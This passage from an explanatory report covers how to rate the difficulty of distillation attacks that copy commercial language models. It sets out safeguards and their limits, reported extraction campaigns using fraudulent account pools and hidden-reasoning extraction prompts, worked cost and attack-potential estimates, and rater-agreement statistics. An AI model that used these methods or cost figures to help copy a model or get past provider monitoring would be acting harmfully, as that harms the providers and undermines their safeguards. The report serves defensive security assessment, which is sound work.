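A limit of 100 queries a day per account would have forced Alibaba to use 30,000 accounts at its peak. That is an obstacle, but Anthropic says one reseller managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The same limit would stop the insurance firm, so rate limits can raise the rating a lot for an attacker with one account but very little for one with a reseller.

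Account checks address the same weakness by making each extra account harder to get. When Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require identity verification and ban users who fail it. But Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, and when Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second. Anthropic now tries to link accounts to the organisation behind them so it can act against them all together.

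A provider has to recognise a campaign from many requests that look harmless individually. Anthropic looks for large volumes of similar prompts on a narrow subject, sent from accounts that behave alike. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies exchange information about suspected campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum. This makes it easier to spot an attacker who spreads queries across several providers.

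Even fast detection lets some data through. Anthropic says it has sometimes banned accounts within two hours of a campaign's start, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. At Alibaba's peak rate, two hours would yield 250,000 exchanges. That is a small fraction of a 151-million-exchange campaign, but over twelve times what the insurance firm needs. Fast detection therefore makes broad copying harder by much more than it does narrow copying.

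The US agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected attackers so that the answers are less useful for training. This would make training harder rather than access, because the attacker would have to find and discard the bad data. The risk is that customers the provider wrongly suspects would receive worse answers without knowing why.

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. A surrogate model trained on marked text may reproduce the pattern, and the provider could then show where the training data came from. This happens after the copying is done, so a watermark makes extraction harder only if the attacker has to remove it. It mainly makes attempts less likely, because a company that fears lawsuits or sanctions may decide not to try. Anthropic's September list of safeguards doesn't include watermarks.

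### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI have put much of their effort into protecting their models' reasoning. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training, and OpenAI also shows users summaries. The original reasoning still exists in encrypted form, and the July attacks were attempts to recover it.

In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer. On average, 54.0% of attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, compared with 0.2% against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) adds that the attacks came from six models and adapted to the target's responses. In a second test, on reasoning from the current request,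 the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

These percentages can be turned into a rough cost. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average for one success. That is fewer than two attempts at 54.0% and 500 at 0.2%. At $0.044 per attempt:

| Reasoning traces wanted | Cost at 54.0% success | Cost at 0.2% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $81 | $22,000 |
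| 1 million | $81,000 | $22 million |

The safeguards would make 1,000 traces expensive for a student but affordable for a company, provided OpenAI didn't close the company's accounts first. A million traces would probably be out of reach for most attackers. An assessor should therefore apply a measured success rate to the number of traces the attacker needs, since the same safeguard can change one rating but not another.

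Assuming that attempts are independent favours the defender. Anthropic describes one company that tried more than 12,000 different requests to see which would reveal Claude's reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the company then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. An attacker who finds one reliable method no longer faces the average success rate. OpenAI's adaptive test partly allows for this, but human attackers with months to work may find a method that its automated attackers missed.

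Hiding the reasoning also protects less than it might seem to. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the exact reasoning, while the other saw what customers see, including summaries of the reasoning. The copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better after initial fine-tuning. After further training, it stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing power tested, and the other copy did better with smaller amounts. OpenAI still concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of dangerous cyber skills. The result gives assessors a reason not to assume that an attacker who can't get the reasoning will fail.

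The insurance firm never had access to reasoning and only wants decisions, so none of this changes its rating.

### Anthropic's claim of a 90 to 99% reduction

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* "early evidence" that its new methods had cut the data harvested by 90 to 99%. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company restricts the movement of reasoning between accounts, uses a two-stage filter to block attempts to extract that reasoning, and bans, limits or charges those who keep trying.

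"Data" here refers to reasoning tokens. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* explains that Anthropic measured how many of them distillers extracted on its own platform. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's claim that this number is now "10 to 100 times lower" than before. The figure doesn't cover final answers, which attackers can also use for training, so it doesn't show that model extraction fell by 90%.

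The remaining data could still be useful. For example, a 90% cut in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave 15 million, more than MiniMax collected in the first disclosure. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million, 1,500 times the number of traces used to train *s1*, so the loss might barely hinder an attacker with a narrow goal.

Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. If an attacker found a method that left no recognisable pattern, the number of extracted tokens would appear to fall even though the copying continued. KultureGeek notes that the figure also doesn't show whether the attackers have moved to other providers. No independent auditor has confirmed the reduction, and Anthropic admits that it doesn't know how long the protections will hold against new methods.

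Zhipu's campaign shows that attackers can switch to a less protected model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's cyber skills but gave up because its cyber safeguards made the attack less effective. Zhipu's employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. A high rating for Fable would have been correct but of limited use to Anthropic, since a less protected model met part of Zhipu's goal. Developers that sell several models should rate the easiest one to copy that would still meet the attacker's goal.

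The safeguards also have drawbacks that could lead a provider to relax them. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. Some developers have had to change their software, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for certain requests that its filters block. It puts the filters' false positive rate at less than 0.1%. Suppose the rate were exactly 0.1% and one request in 10,000 were an extraction attempt. Out of 10 million requests, a filter that caught all 1,000 attempts would also block nearly 10,000 legitimate requests. This is why a provider can't simply make its filters as strict as possible, although legitimate requests would make up a much smaller share of those blocked during a large campaign, when attempts are more common.

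### Two values and a review date

When a target's protections change this much, the assessor should give one rating without safeguards, as RAND's own rating assumes, and another with the safeguards in force. Suppose a company wants 1,000 traces of a model's hidden reasoning to train a narrow skill. Without safeguards, the attack could be "medium", because it takes several steps but only ordinary tools. If the company first has to discover a new way past the protections described above, "high" is more accurate. The insurance firm's attack is "medium" in both cases, because the safeguards in its threat model delay the attack without requiring any new skill.

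The gap between the two values measures how much a provider depends on its safeguards. If safeguards raise a model's rating from "medium" to "high", the model will be easier to copy if someone finds a way round them, so the provider should test them often. If the values are the same, the safeguards don't make this attack harder, though they may still catch other attackers.

The assessor should specify exactly where the value with safeguards applies. KultureGeek reports that some of Anthropic's new restrictions cover only API accounts created since 31 August. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI still had to make sure that copies of its models on partners' services had the same protection as those on its own. Two customers of the same model may therefore face different obstacles, so the assessor should record the model version, the account type and the service the attacker uses.

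Both values also need a date. The one without safeguards will probably fall as tools improve, but the one with safeguards can rise or fall, sometimes within weeks. A rating based on the hidden-reasoning attacks that worked in early July would have been too low once the providers blocked them, and one based on the 0.2% success rate for GPT-6.2 Astra will be too high as soon as somebody finds a reliable new method.

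Three months is a sensible interval between reviews of a commercial language model's rating. The assessor should review it sooner if the provider releases a new model, changes what its API returns or discloses a successful attack, or if a much stronger open model becomes available. If nobody has checked the safeguards by the review date, readers should rely on the rating calculated without them.

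## A complete rating worked through, and whether assessors agree

Two invented cases illustrate the whole procedure, using assumed figures rather than measurements. In the first, a small software company wants to copy how a payroll company's assistant answers questions about holiday pay. In the second, a company that already develops language models wants to copy the coding ability of a frontier model, one of the most capable on the market. That model can repair faults in unfamiliar software, which takes many steps of reading files, changing them, running tests and trying again when a test fails.

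### Two threat models

| Field | Payroll assistant | Coding model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Give the same answers about holiday pay in a rival product | Repair software faults almost as well as the target |
| Access | Text chat for subscribers at $40 a month | Paid API that shows the target's commands and edits, but only summaries of its reasoning |
| Knowledge | Public documentation | Public documentation |
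| Resources | One engineer who has fine-tuned open models; one payroll specialist; 6,000 questions from its own customers; 60 days | Eight engineers experienced in large training runs; an open model with 70 billion parameters; $2 million; one year |
| Safeguards | 400 questions a day; one subscription per verified company | Identity checks; monitoring that closes suspicious accounts |
| Test of success | Same answer as the target on at least 85% of 500 unused questions; the open model scores 60% before training | Repairs at least 60% of 300 unpublished faults; the target repairs 70% and the open model 40% |

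The payroll test measures fidelity because the rival wants the same answers the original model gives. In coding, two very different repairs can both work, so that test measures task accuracy.

### Skill and cost by stage

Both estimates use the prices assumed earlier: $4 per million input tokens, $20 per million output tokens, $3 per GPU-hour and $600 a day per staff member.

For the payroll assistant, the specialist spends four days choosing questions. The engineer spends a day writing a script to collect the answers and eight days training and checking the surrogate. Processor time costs about $15 and one month's subscription $40, so wages make up nearly all of the $7,855 total.

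The cost is harder to estimate for the coding model because each attempt at a repair takes many queries. At each step, the attacker's program sends the target everything that has happened so far, so the attacker pays for the same text repeatedly. Suppose an attempt takes 30 steps, and the program sends an average of 20,000 tokens and receives an average of 500 per step. Each attempt then uses 600,000 input tokens ($2.40) and 15,000 output tokens ($0.30), so 100,000 attempts cost $270,000. A discount for repeated text would make this much cheaper.

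The engineers also need 100,000 software faults to send to the target, each with tests that show whether a repair works. The team takes 20 days to build these, and later uses the tests to discard the target's failed attempts. Collecting the attempts takes another 20 days, and training takes 65. The estimate includes $375,000 for processors, mostly for reinforcement learning after the initial fine-tuning. If the provider's monitoring slows collection to a quarter of its normal speed, that stage takes 80 days and costs another $288,000 in wages.

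The three levels come from Zahid and colleagues, but their definitions overlap, so in both ratings a stage counts as "low" only if it takes a single step, little expertise and no inside knowledge.

| Stage | Payroll assistant | Coding model without safeguards | Coding model with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts | Low, $2,400 | Medium, $96,000 | Medium, $96,000 |
| Collecting answers | Low, $640 | Medium, $366,000 | High, $654,000 |
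| Training the surrogate | Medium, $4,815 | High, $687,000 | High, $687,000 |

The payroll levels are the same with and without safeguards, because the daily limit only makes the rival wait. Training the coding surrogate is "high" because the team must run reinforcement learning on long tasks across many processors and work out why runs fail. With safeguards, collecting is "high" too, because keeping access for 80 days takes skills that the training team may not have.

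### Counting the points

The attack-potential table gives these totals:

| Factor | Payroll, no safeguards | Payroll, safeguards | Coding, no safeguards | Coding, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 2 (13 days) | 4 (27 days) | 15 (5 months) | 19 (8 months) |
| Expertise | 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
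| Total | 5 (basic) | 11 (enhanced-basic) | 21 (high) | 37 (beyond high) |

Safeguards more than double the payroll total, even though the rival needs no new skill. Points and levels can therefore change independently, and an assessor who publishes both should explain any difference.

### The assumption that would change each result

The payroll rating depends on the training stage. If a commercial service would fine-tune an open model on an uploaded file of questions and answers, the ratings for that stage and for the whole attack would both become "low".

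The points depend much more on the query limit. If the limit were 40 questions a day instead of 400, collection would take 150 days and the total would be 30 points, or "beyond high". The rival would miss its 60-day deadline, so the attack would fail.

The rating for the coding model without safeguards depends most on which open model the company is assumed to start from. If a better one needed only 20 days of ordinary fine-tuning, training would be rated "medium". The total would fall from 21 points to 13, because the project would take three months and proficient engineers could do it.

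With safeguards, the same improvement wouldn't lower the level, because collecting answers would still be rated "high". A lower pass mark might lower it. If the surrogate had to repair only 45% of the faults, 2,000 attempts might be enough. The company could perhaps collect those from one account without attracting attention, in which case the attack would be rated "medium" with or without safeguards.

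### Hardest stage, sum or average

An assessor also needs a rule for combining the stage ratings into an overall level. Let low be 1, medium 2 and high 3. The hardest-stage rule takes the highest value. A second rule adds the values, and we suppose the assessor calls totals of 3 or 4 low, 5 to 7 medium, and 8 or more high. A third rule averages the values and rounds to the nearest level.

| Case | Stage levels | Hardest stage | Sum | Average |
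|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll, three stages | 1, 1, 2 | Medium | 4, low | 1.33, low |
| Payroll, with testing as a fourth stage | 1, 1, 2, 1 | Medium | 5, medium | 1.25, low |
| Coding, without safeguards | 2, 2, 3 | High | 7, medium | 2.33, medium |
| Coding, with safeguards | 2, 3, 3 | High | 8, high | 2.67, high |

The first two rows describe the same payroll attack, but listing the testing separately raises the sum to "medium". An assessor who uses sums therefore has to fix the list of stages beforehand. Averages have a worse problem, because adding easy stages makes the attack look easier even though the attacker still has to complete the hard stage.

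The hardest-stage rule is the best choice for skill, because a team that can't train the surrogate gains nothing from being able to write good prompts. But the rule ignores how difficulties accumulate. If the chances are independent, an attacker with a 50% chance at one stage and a 90% chance at each of the other two has about a 40% chance of completing all three. With a 50% chance at every stage, the overall chance falls to 12.5%, even though the hardest stage is no harder. The rule also gives the coding model "high" with and without safeguards, so the stage levels should always appear next to the overall level. Money and staff time can be added up across the stages.

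Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) separates identification, which is working out an attack, from exploitation, which is carrying it out with the method already known. Smartcard evaluators add the points for the two phases because together they make up the complete attack. In the comparison in GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), expertise adds at most 7 points for identification and 6 for exploitation, while knowledge of the product adds at most 9 and 5.

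The same distinction would help with extraction. The first company to find a reliable way past a provider's monitoring may need months of expert work, but a company that buys the method needs much less. The coding rating assumes that the company has to find its own method, and the record should include that assumption.

### The finished record

Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the current edition of the evaluation method, requires evaluators to document tests in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat them and get an equivalent result. A rating record should meet the same standard. For the coding model, it could read:

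| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object | Named model and version, reached through the provider's own API |
| Goal and test | Copy multi-step software repair; at least 60% of 300 unpublished faults |
| Attacker | Eight engineers, $2 million, one year; must find its own way past the monitoring |
| Conditions | Public documentation; reasoning summarised; open model starts at 40% |
| Stage levels without safeguards | Prompts medium, collecting medium, training high |
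| Stage levels with safeguards | Prompts medium, collecting high, training high |
| Overall level | High in both cases |
| Combining rule | Hardest of three stages |
| Attack potential | 21 points without safeguards, 37 with |
| Evidence | No trial. Costs are assumptions. Anthropic reports that companies have tried to copy its models' coding skills, but not how well the copies work |
| Would change the result | A better open model (without safeguards); a pass mark of 45% (both values) |
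| Confidence | Moderate for the levels, low for the costs |
| Rated / review by | 7 October 2026 / 7 January 2027 |

The payroll record would show "medium" in both cases, with 5 and 11 points. Its confidence could be higher because the rival's attack is small enough for the payroll company to try on its own assistant.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Another assessor could read the same threat models and score them differently. Someone who rated the payroll company's window of opportunity "easy" instead of "moderate" would give it 1 point instead of 4. That would lower the total with safeguards from 11 to 8 and the band to "basic".

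To find out how often this happens, two assessors can rate the same attacks separately and compare their answers. Counting matches isn't enough, because two people who chose levels at random would sometimes match. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two raters, allows for this. Suppose assessors A and B each rate 50 attacks:

| | B: low | B: medium | B: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: low | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
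| A: medium | 2 | 15 | 3 | 20 |
| A: high | 1 | 7 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 10 | 25 | 15 | 50 |

They agree on 7 + 15 + 12 = 34 attacks, or 68%. To find the agreement expected by chance, multiply the two assessors' totals for each level and divide by 50. This gives 2 attacks for low, 10 for medium and 6 for high, or 18 in all (36%). Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the assessors achieved:

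κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.68 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often treat values above 0.4 as moderate and above 0.75 as substantial, but these thresholds are conventions.

Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between low and high the same as one between low and medium. Weighted kappa can count the smaller disagreement as half the larger one. This raises the result here to 0.56, because only one attack was rated low by one assessor and high by the other.

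Kappa can also mislead when nearly every attack gets the same level. If A and B each rate 48 of the 50 attacks "low" but rate different pairs "high", they agree on 92% of the attacks, but kappa is slightly below zero. Assessors should publish the whole table as well as the statistic.

### What happened when 196 people used CVSS

The best evidence about agreement comes from ordinary software flaws. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users with an average of 6.5 years' experience. They first asked experienced users which flaws are common and which factors cause arguments, then split the participants into two groups and gave each four short descriptions of flaws to score with version 3.1.

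Participants often disagreed. One flaw lets an attacker store malicious code on a web page, and the code runs when someone visits. CVSS guidance counts the visit as an action by another user, but only 58% of participants chose that answer. Disagreement about scope was more widespread. One participant compared asking ten people about it to getting "10 coin tosses". For every flaw on which the researchers examined scope, about 60% of participants chose "unchanged" and 40% chose "changed".

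The researchers used Finn's coefficient to measure agreement. It compares the spread of the answers with the spread expected by chance, and it suits surveys where many people rate a few flaws. All the values for scope were below 0.1, where 1 is perfect agreement. They used kappa only to check how consistently two researchers sorted the participants' written comments.

Years of experience with CVSS had no significant effect on how many answers were correct, but people who said they used the official documents when scoring did better. About 30% of participants had never read those documents. Wunder and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency comes more from the scoring system than from the people using it, although the personal factors they examined explained only 12% of the variation in correctness.

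Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their original flaws again, mixed with two new ones. The study's main result is that 68% of them changed their severity ratings. This appears to mean that they changed at least one of the two, because only 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43%) changed. Of those, 24 went down and 27 went up, so the changes look more like noise than a general shift in opinion.

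These figures probably overstate how inconsistent CVSS users are in everyday work. The researchers picked flaws and factors that they expected to cause trouble, and real assessors usually know more about the system than a short description contains. Two of the four flaws in the follow-up were also weaknesses that some participants thought CVSS shouldn't score at all.

The study didn't test attack complexity, the factor most relevant to extraction. Experts had told the researchers that it depended too much on context, such as how people normally install a product, and including enough context would have made the survey too long. A good threat model supplies this kind of context, so it may improve agreement. But it can't settle what "specialised" means, so the scheme also needs examples, such as a statement that fine-tuning an open model with standard software counts as "medium".

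### No agreement study for attacks on AI

No published study appears to measure how well independent human assessors agree on the difficulty of attacks on AI systems. The closest is Mansour Bahar and Wazan's study of 56 attacks, but it used three language models as raters and averaged their answers, which hides how often they disagreed.

The averaged answers matched the official value for technical impact, either partial or total, for six of nine software flaws. That is 67% agreement, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out to only 0.4. Nine cases are far too few for a firm conclusion, and the flaws were in ordinary software, not language models.

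Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026) takes its definition of availability from the organisation behind CVSS, but people already misread that definition. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 57% of participants wrongly thought the CVSS availability factor covered data as well as the performance and operation of the affected component.

An organisation can test agreement on its own ratings with fairly little work. Under the Common Criteria method, evaluators repeat a sample of the developer's tests and consider a larger sample if they find differences that nobody can explain. Similarly, a security team with 40 rated attacks could give a second assessor ten of the threat models to rate, with the original levels removed. Ten ratings are too few for a reliable kappa, but comparing the two assessors' ratings stage by stage would show which definition caused each disagreement.

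### Signs of a weak rating

A reader can find many problems in a published table without rating the attack again. Several of these examples come from the taxonomy by Zahid and colleagues, who published enough of their working for others to check.

- The table has no rule for combining its columns, or rows with the same inputs have different results, as with the adversarial prompt and dataset backdoor attacks.
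- The written explanation and the table give different levels.
- Two tables contradict each other. The complexity table says a fine-tuned backdoor needs a high level of skill. The DREAD table gives the same attack 10 for exploitability, which by its own definition means that the attacker uses available tools or public information, or needs no skill.
- The arithmetic is wrong. Zahid and colleagues say that raising the reproducibility of ransomware to 10 would give it an average of 9.5, which is critical. The five scores would then be 10, 10, 5, 10 and 5, and their average is 8, which is high.
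- A number doesn't mean what its position on the scale suggests. A 5 for exploitability looks average, but in this taxonomy it means "very complex", so the 5s for model theft do fit its "high" complexity after all.
- The definitions support a very different score. Model theft gets 5 for reproducibility, which is supposed to require in-depth internal knowledge, although the attack is black-box. If it takes several steps, some skill and no internal knowledge, the three effort factors should be 7.5, 7.5 and 10. The average would then rise from 7 to 9, or from high to critical.
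- The entry doesn't describe the attacker, the safeguards or the test of success. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, criticise existing evaluations of attacks on machine learning for overlooking where a system is deployed and whether an attack is feasible.
- The cited evidence concerns a different attack, such as training-data extraction in support of a rating for copying a model.
- The rating has no date, or gives an average of several raters' scores without showing how far apart they were.

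A missing date may be an oversight that the assessor can quickly correct. Evidence about the wrong attack is much more serious, because it leaves the rating unsupported even if the level happens to be right.
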